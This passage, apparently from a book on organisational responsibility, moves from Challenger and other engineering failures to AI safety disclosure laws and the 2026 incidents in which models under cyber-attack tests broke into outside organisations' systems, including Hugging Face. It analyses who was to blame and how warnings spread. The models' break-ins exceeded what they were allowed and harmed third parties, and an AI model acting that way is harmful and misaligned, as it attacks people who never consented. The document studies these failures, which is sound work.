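Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held most of the evidence. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people. The evening before the launch, he and his colleagues told NASA by teleconference that it shouldn't launch with the joint below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, which had had some of the worst gas leakage. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were in charge of the boosters, sharply criticised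 this advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. They also didn't know about the recent history of trouble with the joint.

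Some of the evidence was in the records, but nobody had put it together. In the teleconference, the engineers talked mainly about the flights with O-ring damage, and these had launched in both warm and cool weather. The Commission added the flights without damage. The O-rings had shown damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Anyone with the list of flights, the temperatures and the inspection reports could have seen this pattern.

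In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers followed the rules and came to accept the risk in small steps. She had begun with roughly the view many people hold, that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, but years of archival work changed her mind. The joint's designers expected that hot gas would never reach the O-rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers analysed the damage and decided there was enough of a safety margin. They then treated later damage as normal if it stayed within that margin, and when it didn't, they found reasons to widen the margin. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She adds that the division of labour hid the danger from senior officials, who received summaries that presented a worrying history as a list of resolved problems. The shuttle's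 24 earlier flights were also weak reassurance, since even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each, there was a 38 per cent chance of completing them all safely.

Vaughan's account explains how decent people could take such a risk, and it gives many of them a partial excuse for the years before 1986. The excuse is weaker for the last evening, when the engineers who knew the joint best told the others on the line that the launch would be colder than any they had experience of. Boisjoly later testified that he felt he had to prove it was unsafe to launch, when normally engineers had to prove that it was safe. The managers who reversed the burden of proof, and those who didn't pass the objection upwards, can't plead that the risk had come to seem normal, because the engineers had just warned them that this risk was not normal.

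The engineers were more like the apprentice who knows the danger but doesn't control the procedure. The officials at the top didn't know about the danger, but they ran an organisation where bad news had to pass through several layers of people with a schedule to keep. Thompson argues that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Officials should foresee that some subordinate will keep quiet about a defect, and ask the contractor directly, but they don't have to foresee which subordinate or which defect.

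### What members owe when they see only a part

The same idea applies to people lower in an organisation. In "Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy" (*Michigan Law Review*, 1992), David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman consider employees who contribute to a harm but may not know what their superiors intend, how subordinates will carry out an order, or what will result. They argue that employees still have a duty to try to find out what their organisation is doing and to report potential problems to their superiors.

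This duty avoids much of the regress argument, because anyone who works in a large organisation knows that they see only part of what it does. That is close to the state of doubt in which Guerrero thinks people ought to be cautious. J, the railwayman, did not need to suspect murder to realise that he didn't know what was in the trains he was sending.

How much the duty requires of someone depends on their job and on what they have already seen. The guard with four injuries in his log has reason to ask what was happening behind the fence at the time. An engineer who has seen no injuries has less reason to ask, though she might wonder whether anyone would tell her about them. A head of safety who has never read the log has hardly any excuse, since the firm pays her to connect the log with the tests.

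Some people avoid knowledge on purpose. Simon, in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, finds deliberate ignorance and calculated ambiguity in modern scandals from Watergate to Enron, and finds lawyers especially prone to avoiding knowledge to limit their responsibility. A manager who says "I don't need the details" may be delegating sensibly or preparing his defence. It helps to ask whether he would have wanted the details of a threat to his budget.

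A duty to find things out is not enough, however. A firm of 500 people contains 124,750 pairs of colleagues, and in any pair each person might know half of what is needed to recognise a danger. They can't all question each other, but they can all report to one office, which takes 500 lines of communication. The people who design the firm decide whether such an office exists. They may be as hard to identify as anyone else responsible, because, as Thompson observes, an organisation's structure often results from many decisions and omissions over many years. The people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to correct it.

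Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the structure, with the authority to change it or recommend changes, so that we'll know whom to blame next time. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to judge individuals. The commission attributed the government's failure partly to a "failure of imagination", from which readers could learn little about whose job ought to change. An inquiry into the fourth firm would make the same mistake if it found only "a lack of communication between departments". It should say who decided that the guard's log would stay at the gate, even if that person has a good excuse.

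### When nobody is in charge

Knowledge of a danger may also be split between firms. *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) opens with an accident in 1982, when a Texan television station was having an antenna put up on a tall tower. One firm, Antenna Engineering, designed and made the antenna, and another, Riggers, hoisted it into place section by section. The last section had microwave baskets on its side that got in the way of the lifting cables. Antenna Engineering declined to help with a redesign and wouldn't let Riggers remove the baskets, because it had been held liable when baskets were refitted badly on an earlier job. Riggers then improvised an extension to the lifting lugs without consulting an engineer and asked Antenna Engineering to check the plan. Antenna Engineering refused, fearing liability if it commented. The bolts on the extension broke, the antenna fell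 and five people died.

Tests showed that the bolts were half as strong as they should have been, and the bolt manufacturer settled out of court. But Riggers had also underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, so even full-strength bolts would have failed unless Riggers had allowed a very large safety margin. Fear of liability kept Antenna Engineering's expertise from being applied to Riggers' plan. The two firms that could have caught the mistake suffered no financial loss.

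Riggers deserves blame for guessing at a load that could kill people. We can also blame Antenna Engineering, even though it broke no contract, because it was the only party on the job that could easily have checked the plan, and it knew that men would be working under the load. Blaming both companies doesn't require supposing that together they formed a group agent.

Virginia Held went further in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), arguing that people with no organisation at all can be to blame as a group. If several passengers in an underground carriage watch one man strangle another, and could easily stop him together, the group is to blame for doing nothing, since any reasonable person can see what to do. Held also considers strangers who could free a man from a collapsed building but disagree about how. They may not be to blame for failing to carry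 out any particular rescue, because it wasn't clear which one was right, but she thinks they can still be to blame for failing to organise themselves into a group that could have chosen one.

Held's kind of blame need not fall on everyone in the crowd. Each stranger could object that he was willing and the rest were not. That clears him of blame if he called on the others to agree on a plan and they ignored him, but not if he stood waiting for someone else to start.

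Säde Hormio's "Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting" (2018) connects this with what people know. Knowledge is unevenly distributed in an organisation, so its design alone can keep members ignorant, and the act that makes their ignorance culpable can be the group's, even if no individual was lazy or callous. Levy similarly holds that institutions can be responsible for what individuals fail to know. Both claims bear on Cy, who couldn't have known of the danger because the firms in his field had never set up a way to send warnings. His excuse still holds, but somebody may be to blame for his ignorance.

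### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young would have advised against looking for someone to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she distinguishes the usual model of responsibility, used to identify who did wrong in the past, from a forward-looking one. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly act within accepted rules, and together they keep up a system that harms the workers. Young thinks most of them are not guilty of anything, but everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to work with others to change the system. How much each should do depends on their power, how far they benefit, their interest in change and whether they belong to groups that can act together.

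Young's approach has a psychological advantage, because people who expect an accusation tend to defend themselves. In *Taking Responsibility*, Houston (2002) describes how white students responded with anger or denial when the philosopher Sandra Bartky told them they were guilty of complicity in racism. Houston suspects that they heard this as a judgment on their worth as people. She suggests they might have been curious instead if told that they were involved in something wrong but weren't being judged for it. An engineer raising the fast procedure with rival firms might do best to start the same way.

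But Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to Young's book, that a responsibility that never leads to blame is easy to put off. If someone has a duty to help change a system this year and does nothing, we can blame her for that next year. Otherwise she could neglect the duty indefinitely without being to blame. Nussbaum seems clearly right, and her point makes Young's view more useful, because people can become blameworthy for leaving an arrangement as it is even if nobody was to blame for it originally.

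### Did the firms owe each other a warning system?

Suppose Ada's, Ben's and Cy's firms, and others in their field, have never shared reports of injuries. Each firm makes 50 runs a year. Each would dismiss one injury as bad luck and start asking questions after a second. The table shows the chance that at least two injuries become known within a year, if each run carries the usual 1 in 100 risk.

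| Who compares reports | Runs in a year | Chance of at least two injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 50 | 9% |
| Three firms together | 150 | 44% |
| Ten firms together | 500 | 96% |

Ten firms that pooled their reports would almost certainly notice the danger in the first year, but if each kept its reports to itself, they could miss it for years, because each would have only one accident on file and could put it down to bad luck. This can happen even if no firm behaves worse than the others.

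Held's test for blame is whether a reasonable person could see the need to organise. The firms can hardly call the idea obscure, since civil aviation adopted it half a century ago. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential system for aviation staff to report such incidents. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs the system, removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. People who report promptly get some protection from penalties.

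The firms are also much better placed than Held's strangers. They have managers, lawyers, telephones and perhaps a trade association, and they can work out the details without an emergency in front of them. They hold back because they fear being sued, as Antenna Engineering did when it would not look at a drawing. A firm that reports its injuries may be giving evidence to the people who will sue it, and if no other firm reports, it learns nothing in return. This is a good reason to protect those who report, as the aviation authorities did, but it hardly justifies having no scheme.

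So the firms did have a duty to set up a way of sharing warnings, because their tests could seriously injure outsiders and they could have shared what they knew easily. Whether each firm was to blame for the lack of one depends on what it did. Suppose a scheme needs ten firms to start and nine have offered to join. The blame then falls on the firms that refused, not on the nine. If nobody ever proposed a scheme, the large firms and the trade association are more to blame than a workshop with three employees, because other firms might have accepted a proposal from them. A firm's share of the blame doesn't shrink simply because there are more firms in the field, just as a passenger in Held's carriage doesn't become less guilty when another gets on and also does nothing.

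Ada could have passed on her figure without an official form. Ben might have left a bulletin unopened too, although an office that expected a signed reply would have noticed. A scheme would have helped Cy most, because he could have learned from it what he could not have discovered on his own, however careful he was. His firm has to explain why it never asked whether other firms' tests were hurting anyone.

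## What do AI developers know about safety, and what must they disclose?

The firms in the engineers' field had no scheme for sharing warnings. AI developers have a partial one, because several governments now require the largest developers to report on their risks, and some companies have agreed to warn each other. Whether a developer could have known of a danger depends on how widely safety knowledge has spread and on who would receive these reports and warnings.

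### What researchers know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI researchers on how well they knew several terms from safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics.

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight means supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as preventing anyone from switching them off. The last two rows of the table contain ordinary machine-learning terms for comparison.

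| Never heard of the term, or only heard of it | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |

Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21 per cent, but this doesn't match the table. There, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63 per cent had heard of it too. The 21 per cent are those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

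These figures measure only whether respondents knew the terms, and some may have known the ideas by other names or by none. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Most machine-learning researchers do this regularly, yet 43 per cent of respondents hardly knew the term. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence, so some respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

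Knowing the term isn't enough either. An engineer could lecture on instrumental convergence without realising that the system she is testing can switch off its own monitoring. Ada knew the injury rate of one procedure, and a survey of terms wouldn't have shown whether her colleagues knew it.

Respondents who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of which warned about powerful technology. None clearly changed people's views. One short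 passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to change people's minds.

The survey probably overstates what AI practitioners know about safety, because people interested in safety were more likely to reply, and Field also recruited safety researchers from a fellowship programme. It shows very little about companies, because the percentages for occupation imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry, and Field didn't separate large developers from small firms. The survey also predates the testing incidents of 2026, which probably taught many researchers about dangers they had never considered.

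The most important result for questions of blame is that 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. A researcher with that view is like Ben when he has read the warning's heading and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being right. An hour's reading may be enough to show the researcher whether his own project is the kind that safety researchers worry about, though it won't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Someone who sincerely thinks there is no danger has a better excuse, unless he reached that view as Mr Potter did, by dismissing the arguments without considering them.

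### Why safety knowledge spreads slowly

Knowledge of AI safety is uneven partly because of where safety researchers publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which deals more with injustice and with harms that already occur. The researchers took 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered most of their 1,780 safety papers by searching the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The newest safety findings often appear first in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong.

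An engineer who follows only the main conferences could therefore miss a lot. A free online article in English is far more accessible than a paper in Tesauro's Manchurian journal, but an engineer still needs some reason to look for it. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently. He also lists the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy.

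The first of these is a poor reason for anyone who thinks a danger is widespread, because the engineers who most need the warning are the ones the researcher has never met. Speed is a better reason, since Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That delay justifies posting a finding online first, but not publishing it only there. A warning also needs wording its readers understand. The term "instrumental convergence" would mean little more to most of Field's respondents than Ada's internal name for the fast procedure would to engineers at other firms.

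People with the same information may also see different problems in it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who build, study or oversee AI tools against human trafficking, and found that workplace and profession affected which issues people recognised as ethical problems. For example, developers use some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also occur in consensual sex work. A developer might see this as a question of accuracy, while someone who supports survivors might think first of the people the police will wrongly suspect. The study did not concern the most powerful AI models, but there too, one engineer could treat an odd test result as noise while a colleague treats it as a warning.

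### What companies keep to themselves

Large developers can discover dangers that nobody else can. Outsiders can rarely examine an unreleased model, and Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university has to spare. Knowledge is also uneven within these companies, since some employees report having little more access to the models than academics do.

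A company that finds a danger can also decide not to publish it. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned to commercial products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work.

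This is anonymous testimony about one company, and Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the safety research done outside the companies. But the testimony is plausible, since companies rarely publicize the flaws in their products. Most worryingly, the review affected which projects people took on, because researchers don't want to spend months on a paper that the company won't release. Such a company has less knowledge to hide because it has discouraged its staff from acquiring it. It resembles J's railway, where his superiors told him to attend only to his own duties.

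### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results.

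Other information goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. All developers above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

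The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but allows developers only 72 hours to report an ordinary incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), most of its duties start on 1 January 2028, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Large developers will then also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these audits with relying solely on documents that developers write themselves.

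The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

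| | To officials | To the public | To peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; report on each new model | No separate duty |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; report on each new model | No separate duty |
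| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; full audit reports | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit summaries | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documentation on request | Summary of the training data | Documentation for firms that build the model into their own products, but not for competitors |
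| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None | None | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, for members |

The state penalties are modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company over the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois can each charge up to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that expected a report to reduce its sales by far more than the fine would need another reason to comply, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a state lawsuit.

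### Would a peer learn of the danger?

Suppose Ada works for a large AI developer and finds a fault in a safety test that most companies use. The test is supposed to identify models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it passes one dangerous model in five. Ben and Cy work for other developers that rely on the test.

Her company probably wouldn't have to report this as an incident. In California and New York, a critical safety incident means death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes similar provisions in Illinois. A faulty test that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't fit any of these categories,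 even though Ben and Cy need to know about it.

If an incident followed, the company would report it to officials. The California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law, and the New York State Senate included a similar exemption. Officials in both states may share the reports with other parts of government, but neither law requires them to warn other developers. They must produce a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Another developer could therefore wait a year for a summary that omits the details it needs. The aviation reporting system also removes names, but its purpose is to share the lessons.

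The duties to publish are more promising. If Ada's company replaces the test, that may count as a material change to its safety framework. The company would then have to publish the revised framework within 30 days and, in California and New York, give its reasons. Ben and Cy could learn from this that the old test misses one dangerous model in five, unless the company says only that it has improved its evaluations. The company may also remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must normally describe what kind of information it has removed and why. It can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so continuing to cite the test as proof that its model is safe would be risky.

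An Illinois auditor might not catch the fault either, because the audit checks whether the company follows its framework, and a company can do that even if the framework's test doesn't work.

The Forum's agreement is the only arrangement in the table that exists mainly to inform peers. A fault in a common safety test seems like a weakness Forum members would want to know about. But if Ben's company is a member and Cy's is a start-up outside the Forum, the warning may reach Ben and not Cy.

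Ada could also act on her own. California protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company who can deal with it about a specific and substantial danger they have reasonable cause to report. This protection covers her if she writes to the attorney general about the test, but not if she writes to Cy, who is an engineer at another company.

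The state laws also leave out nearly everyone who works with AI. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York also exempts academic research at its universities. Sparing small groups the paperwork is reasonable, but a graduate student who discovered the fault in the test would have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

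### Reasons for silence

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or, in many cases, agreeing to hold back their products, so company lawyers are wary of letting competitors exchange information. But Ada's company can publish a warning about a faulty test without making any agreement, and leave each reader to decide what to do. Competition law is therefore a weak reason to keep a danger secret. The legal problem is more serious if the companies then agree that none of them will release a model until they have a better test. Such an agreement might be a good idea, but it would be safer to make it with a government's approval.

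Trade secrecy is sometimes a stronger reason not to disclose. To explain how it found the fault, Ada's company might have to reveal how it trains its models, on which it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a bare warning helps rivals, because it saves them the cost of finding the fault. But the company could gain from their discoveries in the same way. If ten companies each spend $2 million to find a different fault and share the results, each learns of all ten for $2 million instead of $20 million. A company does better still, though, if it uses the others' findings and contributes nothing, which is a good argument for making sharing compulsory.

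The risk of misuse justifies more secrecy than either of these. A full account of the fault might show somebody which questions about pathogens a model will still answer. As with the radio signal that opens gas valves, Ada can warn her peers without giving them those details. If they need the questions to repair the test, she can share them privately, but a leak becomes more likely as more people receive them. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 87 per cent with 200. So it makes sense to share the most dangerous details only with a few developers who can use them to repair the test, and to tell everyone else that the test is unreliable.

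Avoiding embarrassment is a much worse reason not to disclose a faulty test, because the people the test endangers gain nothing from protecting the company's image. The former OpenAI employee's account suggests, however, that embarrassment often matters in practice.

### Who can still plead ignorance?

Large developers can't plausibly claim not to know that their models might help people make weapons, or might themselves carry out cyberattacks without supervision or evade human control. California's law lists these dangers and requires large developers to assess them. The California Legislature also found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frameworks for such risks. A large developer can still be unaware of a particular flaw, such as the fault in the test, if the only company that knew about it kept quiet. That is Cy's excuse, but it is weaker for a company that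 could have afforded to check the test or that turned down an offer to share findings.

An engineer at an AI company may know much less than its safety team. If she helps to train the models, she has good reason to ask what the team has found. If nobody will tell her, she knows she is missing information and can no longer assume that all is well.

A small firm that builds its product on another company's model can fairly be expected to read the published report on that model. If it doesn't, it is in Ben's position. But it can't know about dangers that the developer redacted from the report or disclosed only to officials, and for those it has Cy's excuse. A firm that alters the model, for example by removing its safeguards, must do more, because the developer's tests may no longer apply.

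Academics vary even more. Two thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, so most researchers can't say they had never heard of it, though many could truthfully say they had missed a particular result on a blog. How much this matters depends on what they do. A student who proves theorems about tiny networks endangers nobody by not knowing about scalable oversight. But a university group that plans to release a powerful model for anyone to download should first find out what safety researchers have learned about such models, even if no law requires it.

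Developers cannot plead ignorance merely because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. A company that publishes a threshold for dangerous capabilities evidently suspects that one of its models might reach it.

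## How should blame be assigned for the AI testing incidents of 2026?

In 2026, four of the largest AI developers admitted that models under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The tests measured how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, so the models ran without some of the safeguards that released models have. These organisations were in the same position as the passers-by outside the engineers' fence, since they had no part in the tests and had never agreed to them.

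The largest attack came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. From 11 to 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The other cases in the table happened in tests run by a contractor, Irregular. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes it as an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees that assesses models for the big developers before release. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up gave them access.

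Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement of 4 August by OpenAI (2026). Those for Meta and Google come from *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin dates the cases in Irregular's tests to May, though Anthropic's began earlier.

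| Test | When it happened | When the developer found out | Whom it told | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | By 21 July | The public on 21 July; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Stricter controls on its research systems, even where they slow research; outside reviews |
| Anthropic, tests by Irregular | One case in January, three from April onwards | 24 July; August for the January case | Irregular and the victims on 27 July; the public on 30 July, and in September for the January case | Stopped its cyber tests on 23 July; later added monitoring and new requirements for contractors |
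| OpenAI, test by Irregular | Reportedly May | 29 July, from Irregular | The public on 4 August | Promised to review how outside firms test its models |
| Meta, test by Irregular | Reportedly May | Late July, from Irregular | The public on 5 August | Said that it was investigating |
| Google, tests by Irregular | May (three systems) | Late July, from Irregular | The public by 19 September, after a press report | Unclear |

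### One contractor behind most of the cases

According to Constantin, Irregular has confirmed that the breaches in its tests at all four developers were part of the same issue. For weeks, they had looked like separate failures.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real website. Anthropic says that its three cases involved three different scenarios. Both accounts may be partly right, because the matching name belonged to one scenario while the open connection seems to have affected several. This matters for blame because a careful tester could choose an unlucky name, but an open connection in several scenarios suggests a problem with how Irregular prepared its tests.

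In January, one of Anthropic's models got into outside systems during a test run by Irregular, the same contractor as in the later cases. If either company had noticed, it could have warned everyone else, and Irregular would have had about three months to check its connections before Anthropic's next cases and four before Google's.

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July was the warning that finally led to the discovery of cases at four developers, some of them months old. It concerned OpenAI's own test, which had nothing to do with Irregular. Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, had found three cases by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's statement, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done the same thing in Irregular's tests. Meta and Google heard at about the same time.

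### Who did what

The claim that Irregular or Anthropic was "responsible for the incident" is too vague. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Zoe Porter and colleagues split any claim about responsibility into an actor, an occurrence and a way of being responsible. An actor can be causally responsible for something it brought about, responsible by role because the task was part of its job, legally liable, or morally responsible in the sense that matters for blame. In one of their examples, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software, the safety driver and the company that ran the test were responsible for different things in different ways.

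The table applies this approach to the tests by Irregular, with an extra column for the epistemic condition.

| Occurrence | Who brought it about | Whose job it was to prevent it | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test had internet access | Irregular, perhaps after a misunderstanding with the developer | Irregular; the developer also had reason to check | Both, by trying the connection |
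| A model broke into a real organisation's systems | The model | The developer that trained it, and whoever set the limits of the test | Both could foresee an attack on something within reach, but not on whom |
| The break-in went unnoticed for weeks or months | Irregular and the developer | Both | Both, from records they already had |
| The public heard nothing about Google's cases until September | Google and Irregular | Mainly Google | Both, from late July |

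This section treats the model only as a cause of the incidents. Even if an AI system could deserve blame, that would not much change how much the people involved deserve, just as a thief's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the caretaker who forgot to lock the door.

### What they could have found out

On the public evidence, nobody at Irregular or the developers knew that the tests had an open connection, so nobody was reckless about it. But they knew the other facts that made an open connection dangerous, namely that they had told capable models to attack computers and had removed safeguards that would have stopped the models. Anthropic writes that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Because they had removed the other protections, they had more reason to check that the tests were contained.

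Irregular has a fair excuse for not spotting the attacks themselves. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Anthropic's figures support this. Its July search found six such runs out of 141,006, so someone picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one.

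However, a tester could have found the fault without finding an attack, by trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the run began, which takes a minute or so. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have helped. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, calls the repair "actually very straightforward" in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* and says his company made it the same day.

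Hindsight makes some of this look easier than it was. By 23 July, Anthropic knew that another developer's models had attacked a real company, so it knew what to search for. In January, searching every test run for real break-ins might have seemed a waste of time. But checking the connection didn't require hindsight. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and somebody should have made sure that this was true.

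Lahav also blames time pressure. Irregular normally delivers its results within 48 to 72 hours. Such short deadlines are a good reason not to read thousands of records, but they hardly justify skipping a check that takes a minute. If the developers imposed these deadlines, they share the blame for the slower checks that Irregular didn't have time to do, such as looking up every invented company name again before each run.

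The developers can say that they paid Irregular to run the tests safely. Ben would have the same defence if his firm had a safety department that did its job. The defence works only if the developers had good reason to think that Irregular checked its connections. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing the details of each test with its clients. Both suggest that the companies had never settled who would confirm that a test was sealed. If so, each could have assumed that the other had done it, which was not reasonable for a test of this kind.

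### Every developer had the same problem

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is no better an excuse than Ben's appeal to what everyone else did. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google that the developers have disclosed came from one contractor's tests. They show that several companies relied on the same supplier, but they are little evidence of how careful OpenAI was with its own test.

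It also matters which practice the developers shared. Developers commonly test models without their usual safeguards, with good reason, because they need to know what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed. Some testers also want to connect models to the internet, since real attackers use it. A court would want reasons like these before accepting a professional custom, but nobody has offered one for telling a model that it is offline without checking that it is.

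### Were the warnings prompt and useful?

Anthropic published its report six days after it found its first cases. It took three days, two of them a weekend, to notify the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and it could not at first reach one of them. The two it reached had noticed nothing. Telephoning them on the Friday would have been better, because a company can't shut out an intruder it doesn't know about. The report was useful to other developers because Anthropic explained in it which checks might have caught the problem and urged them to search their own records.

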